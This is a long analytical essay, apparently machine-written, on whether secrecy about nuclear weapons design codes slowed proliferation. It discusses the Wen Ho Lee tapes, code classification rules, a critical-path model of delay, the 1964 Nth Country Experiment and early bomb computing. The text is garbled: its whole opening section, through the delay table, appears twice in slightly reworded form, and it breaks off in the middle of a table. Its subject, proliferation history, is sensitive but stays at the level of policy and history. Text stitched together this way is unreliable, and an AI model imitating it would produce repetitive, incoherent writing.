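# Whether secrecy of weapons design codes slowed nuclear proliferation

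## What weapons codes do and how to measure a delay

A nuclear weapons design code is a classified computer program that simulates an entire nuclear explosion. Its developers adjust it until its results match the records of past weapons tests, and warhead designers then use it to predict how a weapon will behave. In the United States, the weapons laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, built up these codes over decades of testing. Code control takes two forms. Federal law keeps the weapons codes secret, and separate rules require exporters to obtain a licence before sending certain countries civilian programs that model some of the same physics.

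Officials defend controls on weapons design codes partly as a barrier to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that have none. It is much less clear whether withholding codes has delayed any country's first weapon, and by how many years. Any delay is hard to measure because no archive lists the weapons that governments failed to build, and a physicist who lacked a code could seldom have known how much time it would have saved. Secrecy did not stop the states that built weapons, but it may have slowed them.

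### What a first weapon takes

A weapons programme needs four things. The first is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Producing it takes industrial plants that are expensive to build and hard to hide. The second is design knowledge, an understanding of how to make that material explode, which physicists can record in papers, drawings and programs. The third is hands-on skill, much of it tacit knowledge that staff learn from one another and never write down. Finally, the government needs some confidence that the device will work, which it can get from a test explosion, calculation, or both.

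Within months of Hiroshima, Americans were arguing over whether to guard material or knowledge, as Shapin (2021) recounts in *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on American nuclear secrecy. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 favored controlling material and anticipated that secrecy about atomic information would become unnecessary. In the Atomic Energy Act of the same year, Congress instead chose to guard knowledge, which it defined very broadly. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who spent the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos, sides with the report, arguing in *Inference* (2021) that the information needed for a weapon has long been in circulation and that fissile material is much harder to obtain.

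Codes supply design knowledge and some of the confidence that a design will work, but not enriched uranium or people trained to work with it. Glauthier (2000) made this point for the Energy Department in *Oversight on the Wen Ho Lee Case*, while defending the prosecution of a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes. He told two Senate committees that the tapes embodied fifty years of design know-how but were "not a complete recipe" for a bomb, because they left out critical engineering, metallurgy and fabrication information. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein says that nuclear information produces a weapon only when people with the right skills combine it with a very large industrial effort, whereas the code of a computer virus is itself the weapon.

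### The parts of a code package

What people call a weapons code is usually a package of files. Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, the testimony of the Attorney General and the FBI director in the same case, divided the copied material into three sorts:

- **Source code** is the program itself, the instructions that carry out the simulation and let its users compare predictions with test results.
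- **Input files** describe the particular device that the user wants to simulate. Reno and Freeh called them electronic blueprints.
- **Data libraries** hold the properties of materials and the results of past tests.

Each kind would help a foreign programme differently. An input file records a design even if no one runs it. Source code without its libraries provides a method of calculation but not the data it needs. Of those data, nuclear test results would be the hardest for an outsider to replace.

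Some of the public dispute over the tapes came from treating their contents as a single unit. Critics claimed that 99 per cent of the information in the codes was unclassified. Glauthier replied that this was wrong for the files taken together. He said that many of the individual physics models and algorithms appear in the open literature, but that their assembly, along with classified databases and specific weapon configurations, is highly classified. The two positions were closer than they sounded, because most of a weapons code can be ordinary scientific computing while nearly all of its military value lies in the rest and in how the parts are combined.

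American law protects the combination as Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and its use to generate energy, except for whatever officials have released. Such data are "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone creates them, without an official decision. The working test for codes is narrower. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), produced by a panel under Albert Narath, recommended that existing classified codes stay classified. A new code would also be classified if it contained weapon design information or classified material properties, if its developers had fitted it to nuclear tests or other classified experiments, or if it used special weapons methods. The panel limited classification to these codes because the older policy dated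 from a time when only the weapons laboratories had massive computers and sophisticated simulations, and by the 1990s many research centres had both. The panel also thought that skilled investigators could discover facts of nature for themselves, but that findings from nuclear explosions might stay protected for a long time. On that reasoning, a code fitted to test results is a better candidate for secrecy than almost any other physics information.

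A transport code follows neutrons or other radiation through matter, and people use it for reactors, shielding and medicine. It covers only part of what a weapons designer would need to calculate. Transport codes are easily confused with weapons codes because MCNP, the best-known transport code, comes from Los Alamos, and scientists there may work on both. According to the *Lowe affidavit*, the scientist in the tapes case told FBI agents that he had worked on five codes at Los Alamos, two of which were classified because the laboratory used them to develop weapons.

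The rules for civilian software are far lighter than those for weapons codes, which are closed to anyone without a clearance, Americans included. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), the American catalogue of goods and software that may need an export licence, has a short entry for programs that model neutrons, radiation transport or hydrodynamics (the flow of matter). In the version in force in August 2026, that entry requires a licence for exports to North Korea, on anti-terrorism grounds, and to Iraq, on grounds of regional stability. It names no other country, though embargoes and end-use rules can still block a sale, and the Energy Department runs a separate licensing system for nuclear technology.

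Much public argument confuses neutron transport codes with weapons design codes. People who learn that hospitals use a neutron program from a weapons laboratory may conclude that weapons design codes are no longer secret. They may also mistake the release of a transport code for the release of a weapons code because transport codes have some relevance to weapons. We can learn little about the effect of controlling one kind of program from evidence about the other.

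### Counterfactual delay and the critical path

Time to first weapon is the time from a government's decision to seek a weapon to its first test or usable device. Counterfactual delay is the time to first weapon with a control in place minus what it would have been without the control. Historians can sometimes establish the time to first weapon, but they always have to estimate the counterfactual delay.

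The analysis below relies on the distinction between delaying a task and delaying a programme. If fissile material takes ten years, design takes three, and both start together, the device is ready after ten years. If secrecy adds two years to design, the designers finish in year five instead of year three, but they still have to wait for material, so the programme still takes ten years. Material is on the critical path, the slowest chain of necessary steps, and design is not. If the government already has the material because it bought or stole it, design becomes the critical path and the same secrecy delays the programme by the full two years.

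In symbols, let M be the years that material takes, D the years that design would take without secrecy, and s the years that secrecy adds to design. With both tasks starting at once, and nothing else to wait for,

counterfactual delay = max(M, D + s) − max(M, D).

| Years for material (M) | Years for design (D) | Added by secrecy (s) | Programme without secrecy | Programme with secrecy | Counterfactual delay |
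|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 (already in hand) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the top row, design has seven years of slack, so secrecy would delay the finishing date only if it added more than seven years to the designers' work.

The figures are invented, and real programmes are less tidy, which could make the delay longer or shorter. Governments do not always start every task at once. If the government in the top row put off design until year eight, it would finish in year eleven without secrecy and year thirteen with it, a delay of two years. But a government that expected the difficulty could start design by year five and lose nothing. The tasks also affect each other. In the interview with D'Agostino, Wellerstein imagines an official explaining that some withheld fact would show a North Korean scientist how to get a more powerful weapon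 from less fuel. Such knowledge shortens the wait for material, so keeping it secret could lengthen the critical path even when the designers are idle. This seems to me the most serious gap in the example, and it means that a long wait for material does not by itself show that secrecy caused no delay.

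## What weapons codes do and how to measure a delay

A nuclear weapons design code is a classified computer program that simulates an entire nuclear explosion. Its developers adjust it until its results match the records of past weapons tests, and warhead designers then use it to predict how a weapon will behave. In the United States, the weapons laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, built these programs over decades of testing. The two forms of code control are federal law, which keeps the weapons codes secret, and export licensing, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending certain countries civilian programs that treat some of the same physics.

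Officials defend controls on weapons design codes partly as a barrier to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that have none. It is much less clear whether withholding codes has delayed any country's first weapon, or by how many years. Such a delay is hard to measure because no archive lists the weapons that governments failed to build, and a physicist who lacked a code could seldom have known how much time it would have saved. Secrecy may also have slowed the states that did build weapons, even though it did not stop them.

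### What a first weapon takes

A nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, design knowledge, hands-on skill and some confidence that the device will work. Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which sustains the chain reaction, and the plants that produce it are expensive to build and hard to hide. Design knowledge is an understanding of how to make that material explode, which physicists can record in papers, drawings and programs. Much of the hands-on skill is tacit, and staff learn it from one another rather than from documents. The government can gain confidence in the device from a test explosion, from calculation, or from both.

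Soon after Hiroshima, Americans began arguing over whether to guard material or knowledge. Shapin (2021) recounts the dispute in *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on American nuclear secrecy. The officials behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 wanted to control material, and expected secrecy about atomic information to become unnecessary. Congress instead chose to guard knowledge, which it defined very broadly in the Atomic Energy Act of the same year. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who spent the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos, sides with the report. He argues in *Inference* (2021) that the information needed for a weapon has long been in circulation and that fissile material is much harder to obtain.

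Codes supply design knowledge and some of the confidence that a design will work, but they don't enrich uranium or train people to work with it. Glauthier (2000), in *Oversight on the Wen Ho Lee Case*, made this point for the Energy Department even while defending the prosecution of a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes. He told two Senate committees that the tapes embodied fifty years of design know-how but were "not a complete recipe" for a bomb, because they left out critical engineering, metallurgy and fabrication information. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein contrasts nuclear information with the code of a computer virus. The virus's code is the finished technology, so whoever has the text has the weapon, whereas nuclear information produces a weapon only when people with the right skills combine it with a very large industrial effort.

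### The parts of a code package

The term "weapons code" usually refers to a package of files. *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Reno and Freeh 2000), the testimony of the Attorney General and the FBI director in the same case, divides the copied material into source codes, input files and data files. Source code contains the instructions that run the simulation and let users compare its predictions with test results. An input file describes the particular device being simulated; Reno and Freeh called such files electronic blueprints. Data files, or libraries, hold the properties of materials and the results of past tests.

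Each part would help a foreign programme differently. An input file records a design even if no one runs it. Source code without its libraries provides a method of calculation but lacks the data it needs, and nuclear test results are the data an outsider would find hardest to replace.

Some of the public dispute over the tapes came from treating their contents as a single thing. Critics claimed that 99 per cent of the information in the codes was unclassified. Glauthier replied that this was wrong for the files taken together. He said many of the individual physics models and algorithms appear in the open literature, but their assembly, along with classified databases and specific weapon configurations, is highly classified. The two sides were closer than they sounded, because most of a weapons program can be ordinary scientific computing while nearly all of its military value lies in the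 remainder and in how the parts are combined.

American law protects the combination as Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and its use to generate energy, except for whatever officials have released. Such data are "born classified", meaning they are secret from the moment of creation without any official decision. The working test for codes is narrower. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), by a panel under Albert Narath, recommended that existing classified codes stay classified. It recommended classifying a new code if it contained weapon design information or classified material properties, had been fitted to nuclear tests or other classified experiments, or used special weapons methods.

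The panel stopped there because computing had spread. When officials wrote the older policy, only the weapons laboratories had massive computers and sophisticated simulations, but by the 1990s many research centres had both. The panel also thought that skilled investigators could discover facts of nature for themselves, while findings from nuclear explosions might stay protected for a long time. On that reasoning, a code fitted to test results is a better candidate for secrecy than most other physics.

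A transport code follows neutrons or other radiation through matter, and people use it for reactors, shielding and medicine. Unlike a weapons code, it covers only part of what a weapons designer would need to calculate. The two are easy to confuse because MCNP, the best-known transport code, comes from Los Alamos, and one scientist there may work on both secret and open programs. According to the *Lowe affidavit*, the scientist in the tapes case told FBI agents that he had worked on five codes at Los Alamos, two of them classified because the laboratory used them to develop weapons.

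The rules for civilian software are far lighter than those for weapons codes, which are closed to anyone without a clearance, including Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), the American catalogue of goods and software that may need an export licence, has a short entry for programs that model neutrons, radiation transport or hydrodynamics (the flow of matter). As of August 2026, the entry requires a licence for North Korea, on anti-terrorism grounds, and for Iraq, on grounds of regional stability. It lists no other country, though embargoes and rules on particular end uses can still block a sale, and the Energy Department runs a separate licensing system for nuclear technology.

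Public arguments often confuse transport codes with weapons design codes. Someone who learns that hospitals use a neutron program from a weapons laboratory may conclude that weapons design codes are already public. Someone else, who learns that a transport code has some relevance to weapons, may mistake its release for the release of a weapons design code. Evidence about one kind of code is weak evidence about the effect of controlling the other.

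### Counterfactual delay and the critical path

Time to first weapon is the time from a government's decision to seek a weapon to its first test or usable device. Counterfactual delay is that time with a control in place, minus what it would have been without the control. Historians can sometimes establish the time to first weapon, but they always have to estimate the counterfactual delay.

Secrecy can delay weapons design without delaying the whole programme. Suppose that obtaining fissile material takes ten years, design takes three, and both start together. The device is ready after ten years, when the material is. If secrecy adds two years to design, the designers finish in year five instead of year three, but the programme still takes ten years because obtaining the material is the critical path, the slowest chain of necessary steps. If the government already has the material, because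 it bought or stole it, design becomes the critical path and secrecy delays the programme by the full two years.

In symbols, let M be the years that material takes, D the years that design would take without secrecy, and s the years that secrecy adds to design. With both tasks starting at once, and nothing else to wait for,

counterfactual delay = max(M, D + s) − max(M, D).

| Years for material (M) | Years for design (D) | Added by secrecy (s) | Programme without secrecy | Programme with secrecy | Counterfactual delay |
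|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 (already in hand) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the top row, design has seven years of slack, so secrecy would delay the finishing date only if it added more than seven years to the designers' work.

These figures are invented, and real governments do not always start everything at once. If the government in the top row put off design until year eight, it would finish in year eleven without secrecy and year thirteen with it, a delay of two years. But a government that expected secrecy to slow its design work could start by year five and avoid the delay.

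The tasks also affect each other. In the interview with D'Agostino, Wellerstein imagines an official explaining that some withheld fact would show a North Korean scientist how to get a more powerful weapon from less fuel. Such knowledge would shorten the wait for material, so keeping it secret could lengthen the critical path even in a programme whose designers are idle. The simple example leaves this out, which is probably its most serious gap, so a long wait for material does not by itself show that secrecy caused no delay.

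Engineers have built fuller versions of the calculation. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) covers the whole project from uranium ore to final assembly and uses project-management tools to estimate the earliest possible finishing date at two levels of resources. It also estimates the time for a programme that can skip steps because it has acquired stolen enriched uranium, as in the bottom row. In the model, a government can shorten critical tasks by spending more on them, so its response may partly offset a delay. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) includes this response in the calculation. One side finishes as early as it can, while the other uses limited means to push that earliest date back as far as possible. Code control can be compared with other possible means of delay in the same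 way.

A realistic value for s is hard to find. The Department of Energy panel warned that estimates of how long an adversary would need to discover a piece of technical information can mislead. A methodical team may miss the answer for years however much it spends, while a clever one may reach the same goal cheaply by another route.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from comparing programmes that had weapons codes with programmes that did not. There are few of either kind, and they differ in many other ways. A state that obtains foreign codes usually has capable spies or generous allies, who may also have helped it in other ways. Later programmes also had cheaper computers and a larger open literature, so a programme that advanced quickly without secret codes may have done so because it started later.

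Insiders can identify the task that was holding up the rest of the programme, which no outsider can do reliably. But they also have reputations to protect, so a veteran of a national programme has reason to play down foreign help, and a defector has reason to make the programme sound close to success. Even honest insiders can be unaware of help they received. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviet Union used the material from the spy Klaus Fuchs as a goal and a check on its own work, not as a blueprint. A scientist whose superiors steered him away from a mistake might never learn that he had been about to make it.

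Damage assessments, the official studies that follow a leak, draw on secret intelligence and expert weapons designers. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), on Chinese espionage, concluded that stolen American information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons. It also listed other sources of Chinese progress, including conferences, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research, and found that the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". Outside experts reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. It is still biased, because the weapons laboratories, whose secrets were at stake, helped to write it. China had also exploded its first bomb in 1964, so the findings concern later weapons. More generally, a damage assessment starts from a leak, so it cannot show how much secrecy hindered countries that obtained nothing.

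Statistical studies do not depend on any one witness, but they cover a few dozen programmes at most, and governments often hide the date on which they decided to seek a weapon. The effect of code control is also hard to measure because the controls hardly vary. Every programme that began after 1946 faced the same American secrecy law, so the law cannot explain why some finished sooner than others.

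### How much delay each side expects

According to The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein said on a podcast that it was not clear that secrecy does more than "slow things down a little bit", or that it does even that very well. He would rather constrain the development of weapons than try to keep people ignorant. He told D'Agostino that states seeking the bomb have not usually succeeded or failed because of information that someone can write down. Politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage account for more. He does not call the opposing case foolish. Secrecy may be worth having if it adds some time or expense and diplomats can use the time, and a delay may have occurred even if it is difficult to prove.

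Officials and weapons scientists have put the value much higher. The Department of Energy's 2012 web page *Welcome to the Office of Classification* states that "Classification is the foundation of nonproliferation". Reno and Freeh reported to the Senate that Dr Younger, a Los Alamos expert, had testified during the tapes case that the codes, databases and input file could "change the global strategic balance" if they fell into the wrong hands and the recipient knew how to use them. Glauthier spoke of their value for designing advanced weapons. Both claims are about states with experienced designers, so they don't show what a code would do for a state with none.

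The official reviewers were more cautious in their claims about first weapons. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) found that a would-be nuclear state no longer needed classified information to build a simple weapon, though such information could make the work significantly easier. Two years later the Department of Energy panel adopted the principle that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a first-generation weapon and can significantly raise the cost and time of building more advanced ones. This position is closer to Wellerstein's than to the department's own slogan. The remaining disagreement about first weapons is over the length of the delay, which the panel's principle does not specify.

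## The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore (now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) ran an experiment to find out how much the design of a first nuclear weapon depended on secrets. It asked young physicists who knew almost nothing about weapons to design one without access to classified documents. Analysts in Washington had worried for some years about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further states would acquire the bomb, and President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

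James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the results, thought a state wanting a small stockpile faced two large technical problems, making the fissile material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with the design. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the operating rules. The purpose was to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The participants had to aim for a "militarily significant" yield but were given no figure, only the suggestion that a few such weapons should give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

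### Three physicists and a written correspondence

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for other work at the laboratory. All three were new PhDs in experimental physics, but none had worked on anything close to weapons. Dobson had studied beta decay, Pipkorn solids under high pressure and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden remembered trying hard at his job interview to show what little nuclear physics he knew, and finding it odd that the interviewer did not mind.

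A committee of laboratory staff supervised the participants and communicated about the work only in writing, to avoid what Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, called the well-known security leaks of "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee also agreed to volunteer no information. Frank compared the committee to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether the road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

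The designers had security clearances and worked inside the laboratory's fence, because their own design would be born classified. They kept a record of every possible leak, including an odd paperweight on a neighbour's desk. In July 1966 Selden heard someone in the next office drawing on a blackboard, caught the word "detonation", and left.

These precautions slowed the work. The designers spent much of their time wording their requests and puzzling over the replies. Early on, they postponed some questions and dropped others because they did not want to look foolish to senior staff. Frank wrote that they also lacked the "vital feedback process" of defending their ideas before equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds.

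The experiment's treatment of computing matters most for the question of code control. The designers could have Livermore staff run calculations for them. According to Dobson and his co-authors, the designers received the results but not the codes. Under the ground rules, any experiments that the support staff ran for them could draw only on the open literature. By the summer of 1966 a large pile of printouts lay around Selden's desk, and a passing colleague asked whether he was writing a new code.

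Livermore had expected the experiment to take a year. The designers had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted their final one in the second half of 1966. They tested it hypothetically on April 10, 1967, when laboratory staff told them to assume that the device had detonated and gave them the results. They had spent about three man-years. They repeatedly underestimated how long they needed, and wrote that if they had known, they would have submitted a design at the level they had reached in late 1965.

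### The price of the design and the price of the plutonium

In the report's cost appendix, C. R. Henry of the laboratory estimated that a plutonium reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million. Running them would cost about $10 million a year, for several hundred salaries and the uranium. Henry called plutonium the major expense of the weapon. He also planned a separate factory, with a staff of about 400, to make five to ten weapons a year.

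Both figures are imprecise, but not by nearly enough to close the gap between them. The three man-years slightly understate the design effort, because they leave out the staff who answered the designers' requests and ran their calculations. Henry's $60 million is a rough estimate based largely on published prices of power reactors, and he warned that the real cost could vary widely, since a country might also want the reactor for electricity.

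But cost doesn't measure delay, and Henry did not estimate how long the plants would take to build. He expected plutonium to be "the pacing process" in the sense that the weapon factory would usually need only one shift a day because it would be waiting for plutonium. This concerns the rate of output once everything is running, so it doesn't show whether plutonium would determine the date of a first weapon. The design work took just under three calendar years, close to the figure in the critical-path example. A government starting from nothing might well need longer than that for a reactor and processing plants, but the experiment did not measure this.

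The designers also set themselves a harder task than necessary. A mock "Treasury Department" told them their country could afford only one fissile material. They chose a plutonium implosion design, the type dropped on Nagasaki, over a uranium design of the Hiroshima type, partly because implosion seemed a "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem". They said they could have submitted a uranium design much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the Livermore physicists who wrote the official critique, objected that the administrators of a real country might care more about "quick results" than an appealing problem. A government that already had enriched uranium could have needed less design effort than three man-years.

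### Whether the design would have worked

Before releasing the experiment's report, the Energy Department's reviewers deleted its main conclusions, the bibliography and most of the description of the design, so the public argument rests on fragments and one remembered remark. Popular accounts still usually treat the result as settled. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), for example, concluded that a government needs little more than a good library, some metalwork and some electronics to design a bomb, and that only the need for fissile material holds it back.

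Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, noted that press articles that year relied on interviews with the participants, and by those accounts the experiment had succeeded. Dobson recalled that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank took the designers aside and told them that the device, if built, "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to Dobson, this was how they learned the outcome.

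That timing fits badly with the documents from the period. Dobson and colleagues write that the designers received the test results before the briefing took its final form in the summer of 1968. Perhaps those results left out the yield, or perhaps Dobson, recalling the conversation 35 years later, misdated it. The substance could be right either way, but it rests on Dobson's memory of an informal comment.

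In their critique, however, Eby and Germain put the design through the laboratory's own calculations, "using codes unavailable to the Nth Country physicists", and got results that disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, both deleted from the released text. They agreed with the designers that the team had very little firm information about one basic property of the device, and because the outcome was extremely sensitive to a factor that is also deleted, they judged that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They also wrote that another point called for "conservatism" in predicting the yield, which suggests that the designers had guessed too high.

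In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), Alex Wellerstein observed that nothing in the released text implied that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had adjusted their equations against a long record of test explosions, which the three beginners did not have. Wellerstein argued that outsiders could not tell whether the design would have worked, and that people who cite the experiment as proof that weapons are easy to design are going beyond the evidence. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) likewise calls the outcome undetermined.

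Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) weaken part of this case by showing that the designers were not alone in believing in their design. In the 1969 report on the briefings, Frank tells officials that two facts are unclassified: the designers used only unclassified sources, and they succeeded. The same report describes a party that the supervising committee gave on the day of the hypothetical test, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club", to mark the arrival of a sixth nuclear power. A State Department notice of an upcoming briefing called the design "workable".

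These accounts are not independent. The State Department official who wrote the notice had already heard the briefing and was presumably repeating it. Frank had run the experiment, and "successful" may have meant only that the committee accepted the design as credible. But the committee worked at a laboratory with secret codes and real test data, and Frank edited the report that contained the critique. If Eby and Germain had found that the device would fail outright, it is hard to see why Frank would have kept telling cleared audiences that the experiment had worked.

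The critique and Frank's remark are compatible. Eby and Germain attacked the designers' predicted yield, but a device can miss its predicted yield badly and still destroy much of a city. Even Wellerstein's hunch was a yield of probably no more than a few kilotons, "if anything". That would have missed the goal of a militarily significant yield, which Wellerstein took to mean a dozen kilotons or so, but it would not have been a dud. Since the 2025 release, the most likely reading is that Livermore's experts expected a substantial explosion but thought the designers were too sure of its size.

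### What the designers lost by not having the codes

On that reading, the lack of weapons codes made the designers less accurate and left them without a sound basis for confidence, but it did not stop them from producing a design that experts took seriously. The designers were quite confident anyway, and wrote that their final design was "credible without a test". Eby and Germain, who had the codes, could see that some of this confidence was misplaced, but the designers had no way to find that out.

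Not having a proven code probably slowed the designers too, though the evidence is indirect. They felt that the design they submitted had to work. They wrote that preparing it was in one sense harder than preparing a design for a test in which they would take part, where they could have learned from the construction and changed their minds. They also reported that they did not make certain requests, so as to finish sooner (the reviewers deleted which ones), and then spent "considerably more time" satisfying themselves that their estimates were adequate. A proven code would presumably have shortened some of that work.

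The experiment sets a rough ceiling on how much time secrecy could have added to the designers' work, which took under three years in all, much of it part-time. It can't give a closer estimate because no second team worked on the same problem with the codes. According to the 1969 report, almost half of the man-years went on the final report and other documentation, though the designers also found that writing sharpened their understanding. The ceiling holds only for a design of the standard they reached. A government that insisted on well-founded confidence in its design would also have needed codes or a test explosion.

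A government willing to test can do without much of what a code provides, though testing uses up some fissile material and gives up the program's secrecy. A government that wants a weapon without testing it has more reason to want the codes. The designers drew a similar distinction between simple and advanced weapons. They saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which draws much of its energy from fusion, without testing. They added that they had once felt much the same about fission weapons, and that further study might change their minds. Their distinction agrees with the principle that the Energy Department's classification panel adopted thirty years later.

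By 1964 there was also less secret information to protect. The designers named two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had a large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project, had testified in 1945 that the big secret was that "the thing went off". The experiment tested the effect of withholding what was still secret in 1964, so its result cannot be applied to the 1940s, when much more was secret.

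### How far the result applies to a real country

When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have produced the design, Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively and chose its postdoctoral researchers more selectively still, and the three designers were "in the top quartile" of American physics PhDs. But that is a large pool, and a state with a few good physics departments could probably find three people of comparable ability. Wellerstein doubted that three new PhDs have enough of the needed skills between them, but allowed that more senior physicists with some engineering and chemistry might do better.

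The designers' access to computers is a more serious difficulty. Livermore's machines were among the most powerful anywhere in the mid-1960s, and the State Department notice emphasized that the designers could use them. Experienced laboratory staff handled their requests, and the rules required the committee to ensure that each got the best possible response promptly. Few would-be nuclear states of the period could have matched that. The experiment therefore shows what able people could do without secret codes when they had excellent computing, but it provides little evidence about teams that had neither.

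Nobody built the device. Under the rules, the designers were to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so they did not have to deal with fabrication or procurement. The National Security Archive reports that the final design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but machinists still have to learn how to handle the materials. Frank said at the briefings that many people after the war had believed the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find knowledge and understanding, much of which is tacit, far harder to transfer.

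The designers also needed no plutonium, so the experiment may understate the value of codes. A country that has waited years for enough material for one or two weapons cannot risk wasting it on a design that its physicists have misjudged. The doubts that Eby and Germain raised would be a practical problem for such a country, and a good code would be more useful to it than it would have been to Dobson and Selden.

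Other features of the experiment made the work harder than it would be for a real programme. The designers were few, mostly part-time and cut off from expert criticism, and they could not learn from building and testing parts of the device as they went. A government could employ dozens of people full-time, send some abroad to study, and spy. Working inside Livermore may have given the designers occasional hints, because they could read meaning into casual comments from people they knew understood weapons. They did not think this had helped them much, but nobody repeated the experiment elsewhere to find out.

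One question in the 1969 report was what information the designers, in hindsight, would tell their spies to steal. Their answer would bear more directly on the value of secret codes than anything else in the record, but the Energy Department withheld it. The National Security Archive has appealed the report's deletions.

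## First weapons built with little computing

The physicists of the Nth Country Experiment had no secret codes, but they could use some of the fastest computers in the world. The scientists who built the first American, Soviet and British bombs did their calculations largely by hand or on simple machines. In 1945 a "computer" was still usually a person who did calculations for a living. These programmes, and the later ones in France, China and South Africa, are the best evidence of how far a state could get without a weapons design code.

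### How the first bomb builders did their calculations

In *Trinity by the Numbers*, Lewis (2021) traces American bomb computing to the spring of 1942, when the theorists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson set up a group at Berkeley that used mechanical desk calculators. Their estimates helped persuade officials that a bomb was feasible. A year later they set up a similar group at Los Alamos, where the first dozen or so human computers were volunteers, many of them married to the scientists. A typical problem took the group from part of a day to a few days.

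In April 1944 Los Alamos received IBM punched-card machines, and its staff used them for calculations on the plutonium weapon later dropped on Nagasaki. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the first calculation took three months, and the physicist Richard Feynman then refined the process until it took less than three weeks. MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines* that the scientists did not entirely trust the results, and that a group of women worked through the arithmetic for weeks on hand-operated calculators.

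Lewis considers this computing essential to the success of the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. So the Americans did need a great deal of calculation, but they did it without an electronic computer, and no weapons design code yet existed.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*, the engineer Sergei Lebedev had written down the basic principles of his first electronic computer only by the end of that year, so the Soviet bomb designers must have used simpler tools. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Kiselev, 2008) uses archive documents to show that the theorist Lev Landau made an important contribution to the calculations behind the first designs.

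Britain had electronic computers before it had a bomb. The Nuclear Museum dates the first successful program on the Manchester "Baby" to 1948 and Cambridge's machine to 1949. But according to MacKenzie, when William Penney, who led the British project, changed the bomb's design in September 1950, his team used mechanical calculators to estimate the effects. The team tested the bomb two years later.

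The computing that France had in 1960 and China had in 1964 is much harder to establish. MacKenzie does not describe it, and by then electronic computers had spread well beyond the countries that invented them. But neither state could have developed a complete weapons design code of its own, because it had no past tests to match one to, so any complete code would have had to come from abroad. MacKenzie found no sign that either country's designers had extensive personal contact with a team that had already built a bomb, which makes a borrowed code unlikely but does not rule one out.

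South Africa chose the simplest type of weapon, a uranium bomb like the one used on Hiroshima, and had one by 1979 without a full nuclear test. The Americans had also used their uranium bomb without testing it first. Dennis attributes this to a shortage of uranium in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, since the Americans could not have made enough for a second bomb before January 1946. Even so, physicists on the wartime project had regarded this type as the more straightforward choice. A government that chooses it has less need for a test, and presumably less need for a code to replace one.

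The table uses MacKenzie's approximate dates, which run from the start of a development programme to the first test or, for South Africa, the first finished weapon.

| State | Start | First weapon | Years | Computing | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | People with desk calculators, then punched-card machines as well | British scientists at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No electronic computer | Diagram and description of the Nagasaki-type bomb from Klaus Fuchs |
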